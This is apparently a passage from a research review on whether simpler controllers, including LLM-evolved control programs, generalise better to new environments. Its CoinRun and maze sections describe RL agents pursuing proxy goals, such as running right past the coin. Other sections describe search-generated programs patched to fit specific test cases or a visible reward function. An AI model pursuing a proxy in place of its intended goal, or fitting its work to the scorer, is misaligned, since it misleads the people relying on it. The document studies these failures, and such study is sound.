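When researchers compare programs with networks, the two differ in inputs, rewards and search as well as in complexity. Comparing networks with each other can avoid some of this, because researchers can widen a network's layers without changing its inputs or reward. In the best-known such experiments, larger networks did better on unseen levels, contrary to the intuition that favours short rules. But these were held-out tests, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of environment. Other researchers have limited how irregular a network's behaviour can be, or how much information it takes from its sensors, and some of their tests change the environment.

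### Wider networks on unseen Procgen levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) compared four networks on the 16 Procgen games. Three used the IMPALA design with 1, 2 or 4 times the standard number of channels (the feature maps that each layer computes from the image). Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the widest network had about 16 times as many weights as the narrowest. The fourth, Nature-CNN, is a smaller, simpler design that researchers often use for Atari games.

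Each network trained on 500 levels of a game and then played levels from the generator's full range. The larger networks earned clearly higher returns on average, though the gain varied by game. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

At least part of the larger networks' advantage is that they learned the games better. Cobbe and colleagues also trained and tested the networks on the full range of levels, which left no small training set to memorise, and the larger networks did better there too. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that they were better at transferring what they had learned.

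In the same paper, the researchers trained one network design on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Parameter count could not have predicted any of these differences, because it was the same throughout.

In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the "optimality gap" on held-out levels from 0.58 to 0.36. This gap is how far the normalised test return falls short of 1, so lower is better. It measures absolute performance, not the generalisation gap. They started from VSOP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm designed to explore well, and changed it in two steps.

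| Setting | VSOP | VSOP-3D | VSOP-3D+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent frames in the input | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Convolutions | over space | over space and time | over space and time |
| Channels per layer | standard | standard | doubled |
| Batch size | 2048 | 2048 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch of experience | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.0002 |

VSOP-3D improved on VSOP without extra channels. VSOP-3D+ improved on VSOP-3D, but it doubled both the frames and the channels and changed three training settings. Jesson and Jiang didn't have the computing time to test frames and channels separately, so nobody knows how much of the further gain came from width.

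The benefit also depended on the training algorithm. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO the eight frames and the new convolutions, its results did not improve overall and got worse in some games. They conjecture that PPO gathers too little informative experience to make use of a more powerful network, which may then memorise that experience. They did not test PPO with doubled channels.

Keshari's analysis of Procgen gaps did not vary network size, but it affects how to read both studies. Keshari audited published code and found that both code bases measure test returns during training, as a running average over recent episodes. These scores therefore average over successive versions of the controller instead of measuring a single finished one.

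Keshari also compared the standard IMPALA network with an extended one that combines image features at several scales. In heist, the extended network's generalisation gap was smaller by 1.06, but both networks' held-out returns were close to those of random play. In starpilot, the gaps also differed, but only because the training returns did, and the held-out returns were practically equal. A researcher looking only at the gaps would have concluded that the two designs generalise differently in both games.

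### Changed physics, cameras and objects

Recent robotics studies rarely vary network size alone and then test outside the training distribution. *PRISM* (2026) comes fairly close. It introduces a network design based on polynomials and compares it with the original and a larger version of the network used by BFM-Zero, an existing humanoid controller. The controllers had to follow reference motions under normal conditions, with low friction, and with body parts 15% heavier.

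The polynomial design followed the motions more accurately than the other two networks, both with low friction and with a heavier body. The larger network's tracking error rose from 1.09 to 1.59 with low friction, but only to 1.11 with the heavier body. Changing the structure therefore helped more than adding weights, although each design had only one training run.

Other evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests them on simulated manipulation tasks with changes to the camera, the robot's starting position, the lighting and several other conditions. Small changes often caused large drops in success, especially changes to the camera or the starting position. The paper attributes the differences between models to their architecture and training method, which usually vary with size.

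In *ODE Policy* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, large pretrained models generalised far better than simpler policies that map images to movements. Their size or their pretraining could explain this. But within one pretrained model, π0.5, a component for producing movements with only about 3% as many parameters as the usual one did better throughout training. Neither component had pretrained weights for actions. This comparison holds the rest of the model fixed, but the two components also generate movements by different methods.

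A reliable complexity measure would be valuable here because the model that succeeds more often under normal conditions is not always the more robust one. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the model AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of unaltered tasks and CogACT in 94%. When the tests included disturbances such as delayed actions and distracting objects, AVA-VLA succeeded in about 50% and CogACT in about 58%.

### Large networks that compute simple functions

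Parameter count is a poor measure of complexity because a large network can compute a simple function. If a small network makes a robot move right whatever it observes, adding a million zero weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. The extra weights can also be nonzero. Replacing a unit with two identical copies and halving each copy's outgoing weights enlarges the network without changing the function it computes.

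Flatness is an alternative that takes the trained weights into account. It describes how little the training error rises when the weights change slightly. The original argument for it came from the minimum description length principle. If small changes to the weights barely raise the error, a few digits are enough to specify each weight, so the network takes fewer bits to describe.

A serious objection is that flatness can change while the function stays the same. For example, a tiny network with output w₂ × max(0, w₁x) gives the same output for every input whether its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 or w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. In both cases it returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the error is the squared difference. Sharpness, measured as the largest curvature of the error at these solutions, is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which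 is 4 for the first pair of weights and about 200 for the second.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* and proposed a measure that avoids it. Their measure is the probability P(f) that a network with randomly chosen initial weights computes the function f. Rescaling a trained network does not change P(f), because the network still computes the same function.

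P(f) can take the place of 2^(−L) in the Occam bound, so probable functions count as simple. For a network that makes no mistakes on m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

For example, a function with a probability of 2^(−50) that fits 1000 examples has a guaranteed error rate below 4%, with δ = 0.05.

The experiments used two simplified image tasks, telling digits 0–4 from 5–9 and telling cars from cats. Zhang and colleagues needed networks that fit the training images perfectly but differed in test accuracy, so they added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training set. P(f) tracked test accuracy closely, while flatness was a noisier predictor. Switching to other common optimisers broke the relation between flatness and accuracy in several cases but hardly affected the relation between P(f) and accuracy.

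They also rescaled the weights of a trained network by a factor of 5.9. Its sharpness jumped but fell quickly with further training. This suggests that ordinary training rarely ends at such artificially sharp points, so the objection may matter less in practice.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, defend a modified form of flatness for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the tiny network above, that sum is 2 for the first solution and about 100 for the second, so weight decay would favour the first. Their measure is

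soft rank = Σ h / (h + λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and the sum runs over the curvatures h in the principal directions. Each direction much more curved than λ contributes almost 1, and each much flatter direction almost 0. The soft rank therefore counts roughly how many directions the data have pinned down. Under certain conditions, including that the network's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, Shoham and colleagues prove that it determines the expected generalisation gap in large samples.

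All of this concerns new examples from the training distribution, and Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from image classification. They calculated P(f) from each network's answers on both the training and test images, though without using the correct test labels. Applying it to a controller would therefore require observations from the new environment beforehand, and the observations a controller receives depend on its own actions.

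P(f) may also be higher for the wrong controller. In a small experiment with seven binary inputs, the most probable functions were the constant ones, which give the same answer to every input. The corridor controller that always moves right is a constant function. If random networks for the corridor also tend to produce constant functions, P(f) would be higher for this controller than for one that seeks the goal.

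### Action sequences that compress well

Another option is to measure complexity from the controller's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* does this with LZ-SAC, a variant of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Ordinary SAC pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration. LZ-SAC keeps the bonus but also charges for actions that make the recent sequence of actions harder to compress:

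adjusted reward = reward − α log π(action | state) − α × (increase in compressed length)

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and α, usually 0.1, sets the strength of both terms. LZ4, a standard compression program, gives the compressed length of the recent actions with and without the newest one. A regular gait adds little to this length because each action continues a pattern, whereas an agent that makes a different small correction at every step keeps adding to it.

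In eight simulated control tasks, with five runs each, LZ-SAC at worst matched SAC. It usually learned faster and often reached a higher final return. The study also tested SPAC, which replaces the compression program with a network that learns to predict the agent's next action. SPAC learned even simpler behaviour, such as holding one of the walker's motors at a constant value, but its return was about 75% of LZ-SAC's in the running, walking and hopping tasks.

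The researchers then added random noise at seven strengths to the observations in seven of the tasks. Averaged over the tasks, LZ-SAC had the highest return at every strength. However, with noise it kept 28% of its noise-free return, while SAC kept 30%.

These figures provide no evidence that compressing actions made the agent more robust than SAC. For example, if SAC earns 100 without noise and 30 with it, an agent that keeps 28% of its return still earns more under noise if its noise-free return is at least 108. LZ-SAC's advantage under noise could therefore come entirely from learning the tasks better. The researchers nevertheless attribute some of the robustness to the preference for simple sequences.

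SPAC lost a smaller share of its return than LZ-SAC but earned less at every noise level, so LZ-SAC is the better choice for absolute return. The experiment changed only the observations, so it did not test uneven ground, where a repetitive gait might do worse because the robot has to vary its steps.

### Controllers that use few bits of observation

A controller can also be simple in how little it takes from its sensors. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine trained agents with a limit on the number of bits they could use. One network turns each observation into an internal code, and another predicts that code from the previous code and the last action. The agent pays only for what the prediction missed:

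adjusted reward = reward − λ × [log φ(code | observation) − log m(code | previous code, last action)]

φ gives the probability of the code once the observation is known, and m gives its probability according to the prediction. If the observation only confirms the prediction, the two are equal and the cost is zero. Training adjusts the price λ to keep the agent within its limit.

An agent can save bits by ignoring details or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a simulated driving task, agents with tighter bit limits overtook fewer cars. In another, where the agent had to stay in its lane, it left a longer gap to the car ahead when the limit was tighter. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, because it then needed to know that car's exact position.

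Agents could still learn useful behaviour under very low information limits. With 0.3 bits per observation, an agent learned to control a two-legged walker and achieved a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best earlier compression method at the same limit.

The robustness tests changed the environment after training. When the researchers withheld some of the observations, the agent filled the gaps with its own predictions and earned more reward than the alternatives. They also made a simulated four-legged robot heavier and its surroundings more slippery, and the compressed policies performed better than an uncompressed one. When an adversary disturbed the robot's motion, agents using fewer than three bits stayed upright and the rest flipped over.

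This is some of the best evidence that simpler controllers can be more robust outside the training distribution. The comparison between policies limited to 0.3 and 3 bits changes only the limit, not the training method. But policies that use few bits often get less reward in training, and the mass and friction tests used only one kind of robot.

Caution may explain part of the result, as it did in car racing. An agent that keeps its distance because close driving requires too many bits is also likely to survive other surprises. If so, a reward that directly discouraged risk might work just as well without limiting information. The experiments don't separate the effect of caution from that of the information limit itself.

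The paper's theory covers less than its experiments do. The paper proves that if an agent uses C bits in total, with later bits counting for less, then acting without any observations reduces its return by at most √(C/2) times the largest possible return. At 0.3 bits per observation and a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 30, so the permitted loss exceeds the largest possible return. Another result bounds overfitting, but only for new environments drawn from the training distribution.

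Withholding accurate information can help as well. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), some driving policies received correct labels for the road surface, while others had to infer the grip from the car's sideways speed and rate of turning. On a track with patches of ice, the policies without labels drove more conservatively and were more robust.

### Linear policies and varied starting positions

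Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, asked how simple a policy could be and still control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots. They tested linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. They also tested slightly richer RBF policies, which pass the readings through randomly chosen sine functions before taking a weighted sum. The table compares the average returns of both kinds of policy with published results for neural networks.

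| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3651 | 3810 | 3668 |
| Cheetah | 4149 | 6620 | 4800 |
| Walker | 5234 | 5867 | 5594 |
| Ant | 4607 | 4816 | 5007 |
| Humanoid | 6440 | 6849 | 6482 |

The simple policies were competitive on most of the tasks, but they were not robust. A walker trained only from upright starts near its normal stride fell over after a small push and could not get up. A swimmer could not turn back after the researchers changed its heading. Although these policies had far fewer weights than ordinary networks, they worked only in the narrow range of situations they had met in training.

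The researchers then varied the starting positions. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, and the swimmer started facing random directions. They also adjusted the rewards and no longer ended an episode when the robot fell. To separate the effects of these changes, they trained one set of policies without early endings but with the original narrow range of starts, and another with no early endings and varied starts.

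The test measured how far each robot travelled when the walker and hopper were pushed for half a second and the swimmer was turned by up to 90 degrees. None of the policies had been trained with pushes. Varied starts were important for the best results, although they don't change the policy's size.

On the broader task, the modified walker, an RBF policy with 500 sine functions learned best, followed by a neural network. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. A policy can evidently be too simple to learn all the behaviour that robustness requires. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly calls linear models unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks are too limited to settle which kind of policy is best.

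### Running past the coin

A policy that uses little information may be ignoring its goal. The clearest example is the CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin. To find out what these agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agents that reached the wall kept running through it in all 114 cases. They had therefore learned to move right, rather than to find the coin or the wall.

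PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them.

More training levels of the same kind do not solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* replicated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory. It used ten training runs and about 100 million levels with the coin at the end. The agents still earned nearly the same reward in altered levels whether or not the coin was visible. For comparison, 10,000 levels were enough to close the performance gap between training and held-out levels in the original Procgen experiments.

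Another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how success rates can hide the failure. Its agent picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The agent ran past coins instead of seeking them out, and its small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

A little variety in the coin's position greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, but agents in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues needed much more. Agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within increasingly large regions around the corner, but the agents kept using its usual location as a cue until the region was quite large.

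Other tests suggest that simplicity only partly explains which wrong goal an agent learns. In one maze, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. "Yellow" and "line" are about equally simple to describe in words, so the preference probably comes from how the network processes images.

In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. They suggest that a substitute goal may be easy to learn because it is simpler than the real one, or just because it provides feedback more often.

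None of these experiments varied network size while keeping the levels fixed. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists the effect of scale among its open questions.

### When ignoring an input helps

In the corridor, the controller that always moves right ignores both the number on the wall and the goal. Neither input improves the return in the training levels, so a penalty on information removes both. In new levels, ignoring the number is harmless but ignoring the goal is harmful, and a measure of how much information the controller uses also can't distinguish the two.

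Even if the goal sometimes moves in training, too high a penalty per bit can have the same effect. Suppose success gives a return of 1 and the goal is on the left in 2% of levels. A controller that always moves right uses no information and has an average return of 0.98. A goal-seeking controller has a return of 1 but needs an average of 0.14 bits per level to distinguish left from right. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, its adjusted return is 0.986, which is still higher than 0.98. With a penalty of 0.2, it falls to 0.972, so always moving right is better. A strong penalty that protects a controller from sensor noise could therefore also make it ignore the goal's position when that information is rarely needed.

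The minimum description length account of shortcuts, which is based on the length of the model, leads to the same conclusion. Restricting the inputs by hand helped in most of the Karel tasks, but it works only if somebody knows which inputs will matter after the environment changes.

Vision-language-action models have a similar weakness. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions reduced success by an average of about 25 percentage points, less than almost any other change. Further tests suggested that the models relied less on the instruction than expected and may have inferred the task from the scene, so the relatively small drop may not reflect good understanding of language. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise concludes that models appear robust to changed instructions largely because they overfit. Success rates above 90% on the standard test nearly collapsed when the researchers moved the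 objects or slightly changed the task.

A researcher can test a network of any size by hiding the goal in ordinary training levels, as with the invisible coin, and seeing whether the controller's behaviour changes. If the controller still runs to the end of the level as before, it is not using the coin. This check requires no access to the new environment, but the researcher has to guess which input the controller might be ignoring.

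## Control code written and evolved by language models

A language model can write a controller as Python code, and a search program can improve it by repeatedly prompting the model for revisions and testing them in a simulator. FunSearch found its program for the Sparse Maze this way. These searches should be a good source of evidence about complexity, because each one produces dozens or hundreds of programs for the same task, in the same language and with recorded scores. But published results often give the scores without the program lengths, and the best data on length come from programs that turn inputs into outputs, not from controllers.

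### How the search works

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search on LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad.

1. The language model writes ten programs. Each reads the craft's position, speed and tilt and chooses one of four engine commands.
2. The simulator runs every program for ten episodes, and the average reward becomes its score.
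3. The search selects parents, favouring programs with high scores.
4. A prompt shows the parents to the model and asks for improved versions.
5. The new programs compete with the old ones for places in the population, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Versions of this method differ mainly in what the prompt contains. Some include only the code and its score, while others add a description of each failure, episode statistics or a picture of the craft's path.

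Detailed feedback helps the model find faults, but it can also make programs long and brittle. If the craft tips over in one of the ten episodes, the model could revise its steering rule or add a condition that applies only in that situation. Both edits may raise the score equally, and the condition is easier to write. After many rounds, much of the program may consist of such conditions, each fitted to the test case that prompted it. A program can also overfit without growing, for example if the model changes a tilt threshold from 0.05 to 0.07 to suit one episode.

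### Programs that fit every example

In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a search system called DIO-Agent on tasks that require working out a rule from examples. For each task, DIO-Agent gets eight inputs with their correct outputs and produces a program, which must then give the right output for 15 hidden inputs.

One example in the paper is a function that returns the prime factors of a number, such as [2, 2, 3] for 12. A program that memorises the examples, with a separate condition for each number, fails on 9 if 9 was not among them. A pair of loops that keeps dividing by the smallest possible factor is shorter and works for every number. But if the examples had included only prime numbers, the single line `return [n]` would have fitted them all, and it is shorter than the correct program.

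DIO-Agent reveals the examples in stages, starting with the simplest. The best program from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. At each step, the prompt contains a parent program, the two best programs from the same population, one random program and some of the parent's errors. The model proposes an edit, which the system tests and scores:

score = accuracy − 0.1 × complexity − 0.1 × memorisation

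The memorisation term penalises code that copies the examples. The prompt also instructs the model to try simple constructs first and to use conditions and loops only when constants and variables are not enough.

Dong and colleagues analysed program length in 115 runs, leaving out tasks with images. In 73 runs the program passed every hidden test, and in 42 it failed at least one. Of the 42 programs that failed, 36 had a perfect score on the final training stage. These 36 averaged 834 characters, while the 73 that passed averaged 250.

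The paper's definition of a solution requires a program to fit every visible example. If all 73 successful programs did so, then a third of the programs with perfect training scores failed, and the comparison of lengths is between programs with equal training scores, unlike most comparisons of controllers. But it mixes easy and hard tasks, as do the pooled results of Helmuth and colleagues. The table shows how much the failed programs differed between groups of tasks.

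| Task group | Tasks | Failures after perfect training | Average length of failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15 | 9 | 1,092 characters |
| Core | 12 | 6 | 807 |
| Geometry | 18 | 7 | 247 |
| Extra | 35 | 11 | 759 |
| Bit parity | 13 | 2 | 2,268 |
| Sequences | 18 | 1 | 743 |
| Newtonian physics | 4 | 0 | none |

The failed geometry programs were as short as the average successful program, so a limit on length would not have caught them. A simple but wrong formula may have fitted their eight examples. The paper does not give the length of successful programs in each group, so the table can't show whether failures were longer than successes on similar tasks.

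The long programs survived even though the score penalised complexity. With eight visible examples, each additional correct answer raises accuracy by 0.125. If the complexity term runs from 0 to 1, its penalty is at most 0.1, so it cannot by itself outweigh the gain from a patch that fixes one more example.

The instruction to try simple constructs first seems to have helped a little. Without it, the system solved one fewer of the 35 algorithm tasks and two fewer of the 18 geometry tasks, with no change on the 62 basic tasks. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

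### How much difficulty explains

Dong and colleagues did adjust for difficulty in another analysis, which followed how each program's complexity changed from stage to stage. They estimated each task's difficulty from other methods' results and compared the actual success rate with the rate expected at that difficulty. In the table below, the expected rate is the actual rate minus the difference they report.

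| Complexity across stages | Runs | Actual success | Expected success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fell | 173 | 91% | 70% | +21 |
| Stayed stable | 203 | 69% | 72% | −3 |
| Rose, then fell | 148 | 62% | 57% | +5 |
| Only rose | 207 | 24% | 47% | −23 |
| Fell, then rose | 44 | 66% | 44% | +22 |
| Mixed | 29 | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Programs that only shrank succeeded 67 percentage points more often than programs that only grew. After adjusting for difficulty, the difference is 44 points, so difficulty explains about a third of the original difference. This is fairly good evidence that programs that grow steadily during a search are more likely to fail.

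It is weaker evidence about the length of the finished program, because a program can grow steadily and end up shorter than one that has been shrinking. Programs that shrank and then grew also did much better than expected, although there were only 44 of them. The 804 runs also include repeated tasks, with about seven runs per task if they cover the same 115 tasks.

Growth may also be a result of failure rather than its cause. When a stage reveals new examples, a program with the wrong rule probably needs another patch, while one that already contains the right rule needs no correction. The new examples act as a small held-out test, and growth is partly a sign that the program failed it. Shortening the program without finding the right rule might not improve it at all.

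Randomly deleting code, which repaired many of Helmuth's programs, could help separate these explanations. If shortened versions of the 36 failed programs passed the hidden tests, the extra code was causing the errors. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task would also remove the effect of task difficulty more completely than the statistical adjustment does.

Even a clear result would not settle the question for controllers, because these are input-output programs, like Helmuth's, and they were tested on held-out examples from the same generators as the visible ones.

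### Lunar landings and car races

In LunarLander, the better programs were longer. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model: FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which uses several kinds of edit, and EvoEngineer, which adds descriptions of failures and hints about the task. They also ran EvoEngineer for longer. An episode counts as a success if its total reward is at least 200.

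| Search | Requests to the model | Lines of code | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 20–35 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 25–40 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 30–50 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, extended | about 200 | 59 | 144 | 70% |

This doesn't show that length helped, because the prompts and the amount of search differed too. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how longer search affected program length. Its discussion describes a fall from 80 lines to 59, but its results, like the table, list 30 to 50 lines for the shorter EvoEngineer runs.

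These results come only from the training environment, so they provide no evidence about transfer. The 59-line program divides the descent into three phases and uses fixed thresholds for speed, tilt and position. One line fires the main engine near the ground if the craft is falling faster than 0.2. That threshold might be too low or too high under different gravity, and the number of lines would not indicate which.

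In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested their programs on new cases. Their system, MLES, stores each program's code with a short explanation of its strategy. It uses a model that can read images, and its prompts include pictures of how the program behaved. They trained programs on five LunarLander starts and four racing tracks, then tested them on ten new cases of each task. These were held-out tests, since the new cases differed from the training cases only in their random seeds.

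On LunarLander, where a score above 1 means a safe landing in every case, the average score fell from 1.09 in training to 0.82 in testing. In racing, the average share of the track completed fell only from 98% to 96%. The hand-supplied starting program completed only about 18% of the track in both training and testing.

Hu and colleagues do not include program length in their main results, but another of their experiments is relevant to complexity. They combined the 16 programs in the final population into one controller. On LunarLander, the programs voted on each action. In racing, the controller averaged their steering, throttle and brake commands.

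| Controller | Landing, training | Landing, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| 16 programs combined | 1.032 | 0.901 | 96.9 | 97.9 |

The combined controller contains far more code than a single program, yet it did worse in training and better in the tests. The same thing happened with programs from EoH, whose test score in racing rose from 79 to 85. This is probably because the programs make different mistakes, so a vote or average cancels some of them. The combined controller may therefore behave more regularly than its parts despite its length. Program size cannot capture this regularity, though a measure based on behaviour might.

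Results from one language model may not carry over to another. In racing, GPT-4o-mini used 2,000 requests to reach its final training score of 98. Starting from the same program, GPT-5-mini matched that score after 346 requests. A stronger model may need fewer patches, so the relation between program length and failure could change as models improve.

### A steel mill outside its usual range

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), the most useful controller study for this question, tested 174 programs in conditions outside the range used in the search. The programs control a simulated mill that rolls hot steel slabs to a target thickness in at most 25 passes. Before each pass, a program sets the thickness reduction, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The reward also depends on the steel's temperature and the size of its grains.

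During the search, the language model received results from eight scenarios, with the reward broken down into its components. The prompt also contained the source code of the environment and the reward function, so the model could fit its rules to the exact way the simulator would score them. The researchers did not test the effect of giving the model less feedback.

They evaluated two collections of programs on 81 scenarios within the usual range. One had 18 programs from the run that produced the best program, and the other had 156 from a series of 15 shorter searches. They then used 42 out-of-distribution scenarios, including thicker slabs, thinner targets and mills with different limits.

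Programs that did well in the usual range generally did well outside it. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.94 in the larger collection and 0.67 in the smaller one. In the larger collection, scores in the usual range already predict most of the ranking outside it, so program length could add little to the prediction. The high correlation also means that if longer programs score somewhat better in the usual range, they cannot score much worse outside it.

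Longer programs apparently scored better. Siboni and colleagues used an automatic checker to look for risky code, and the number of warnings rose slightly with reward (rank correlation 0.16). They explain that better programs are longer and so trigger more warnings. But the paper does not list the programs' lengths or compare them with out-of-distribution scores.

Even when the correlation across a collection of programs is high, the top-scoring program can fail seriously. The program with the best search score got stuck in five of the 42 out-of-distribution scenarios. A much simpler hand-written controller with three rules completed 40 of the 42, although its average reward in the usual range was 47, compared with 61 for the best evolved program.

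The failure came from a tiny numerical error. In one scenario, the program had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The mill allowed a reduction of at most 3.4 mm, and the program's rule for finishing in one pass applies only within that limit, so the extra 0.000015 mm kept the rule from applying. Another rule then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated this request until the episode ended.

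Shortening this program would not necessarily help. It contains a branch that can never run because an earlier line handles every case where it would apply, so deleting that branch would not fix the fault. One possible fix would lengthen the program by adding a rule that always requests at least 1 mm when that much remains and the mill allows it.

The checker missed the fault because its rules covered safety but not progress. It proved that none of the 174 programs would roll a slab too thin, but a program that does nothing would also pass that test. Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line requirement for progress would have exposed the fault before deployment.

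Using several programs also helped. The researchers used the 81 ordinary scenarios to choose four programs from each collection, then simulated each set of four in every OOD scenario and kept the best result. The set from the smaller collection completed 41 of the 42 OOD scenarios, and the set from the larger one completed all of them. As with the combined MLES controllers, more code gave better results. However, this method requires an accurate simulator of the new conditions, so it does not predict which program will work.

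### Evolving the environments too

Patches are less likely to fit only a few cases if the test cases keep changing. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write both the controllers and their environments. The model revises the latest controller for the current environment, and the system keeps the best revision. The model then revises the environment, and the system keeps the version in which the existing controllers do worst.

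Because the newest controller may fail in old environments, COvolve picks a controller at random at the start of each episode. It sets the probabilities to make the average success rate in the worst environment as high as possible:

choose p to maximise the smallest value, over environments j, of Σ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of using controller i, and mᵢⱼ is its success rate in environment j. Suppose one controller succeeds 100% of the time in environment A and 20% in B, while another succeeds 40% of the time in A and 80% in B. Using the first controller a third of the time and the second otherwise gives an average success rate of 60% in both environments. Either controller alone would succeed at most 40% of the time in its worse environment.

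The team evolved controllers for grid mazes and for simulated driving in one town, then tested them in three standard mazes and in a second town that the search had not used. The table gives the average success of the newest controller, an equal mixture of all controllers, and the COvolve mixture.

| Test environment | Newest controller | Equal mixture | COvolve mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
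| Door and key | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Second town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The mazes are a weak test of robustness, because Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as substantially simpler than the evolved ones. The driving result is more informative, but it comes from only two evolutionary runs, so the difference between 62% and 71% is uncertain.

The equal mixture includes the early controllers, so its poor results imply that they did much worse than the newest one. In the paper's examples, maze programs began with basic navigation and later gained code for keys, doors and better route planning. The early programs were probably shorter, although the main results do not report length. If so, they failed because they lacked code that the new environments required. This kind of growth differs from patching because a rule for picking up the right key applies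 in every maze with a locked door.

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) studies two longer tasks. In one, a robot arm solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving objects in a legal order, and in the other, an agent handles objects in simulated homes. A language model first writes several programs for scoring behaviour, and a language model votes repeatedly to choose which to keep. The chosen program stays fixed while the search improves the controller.

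The search makes small edits one at a time and keeps a list of those that failed so the model can avoid repeating them. It also tries larger changes and combinations of two programs. The resulting controllers succeeded more often than those from two earlier evolutionary methods and transferred better to new object arrangements and unseen homes. The best Hanoi program also ran on a physical robot arm. These tests compare search methods rather than programs of different lengths, so the better transfer could come from the scoring program, the record of failed edits or the mix of changes.

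### Measuring the programs that already exist

Researchers could use data from the steel mill study to answer the question about length without running new simulations. Both collections of programs have been released with their evaluations. Researchers could count the tokens in each program, group programs with similar scores on the 81 ordinary scenarios, and test whether the shorter ones in each group did better on the 42 OOD scenarios. They could also test other measures, such as the number of branches or sensor readings. For example, 92 of the 174 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the checker's test inputs, and it is unknown whether those programs transferred better or worse than the others.

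The main difficulty, as with Barate and Manzanera's populations, is that programs from the same search share code. The 156 programs in the larger collection are therefore closer to 15 independent samples than to 156. The analysis would have to compare programs within each search and then check whether the pattern repeats across searches.

MLES and MEMENTO also have public code, which would let researchers rerun the searches and save every program. They would need to remove comments before measuring length, because MLES programs contain detailed comments and MEMENTO stores a summary of each edit in the program's text. A raw character count of a MEMENTO program would partly measure the number of edits.

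Library functions cause a less obvious problem, because a call to one takes a few tokens even if it runs thousands of lines of code. The racing programs in MLES, for example, used OpenCV, an image-processing library. The `approach` operation in the corridor example has the same problem, but here the language model can call a very large set of functions that other people have written.

A program's organisation can matter as well as its length. In the OPINE-World experiment by Courtis and colleagues, programs written from the same evidence differed in how well they predicted new events, depending on how the language model had to arrange its code. A study of evolved controllers could test this by asking a model to rewrite each program in several styles without changing its behaviour, then continuing the evolutionary search from each version. Because all versions of a program would start with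 the same behaviour, any later difference in transfer would come from how the code's form affected the search.
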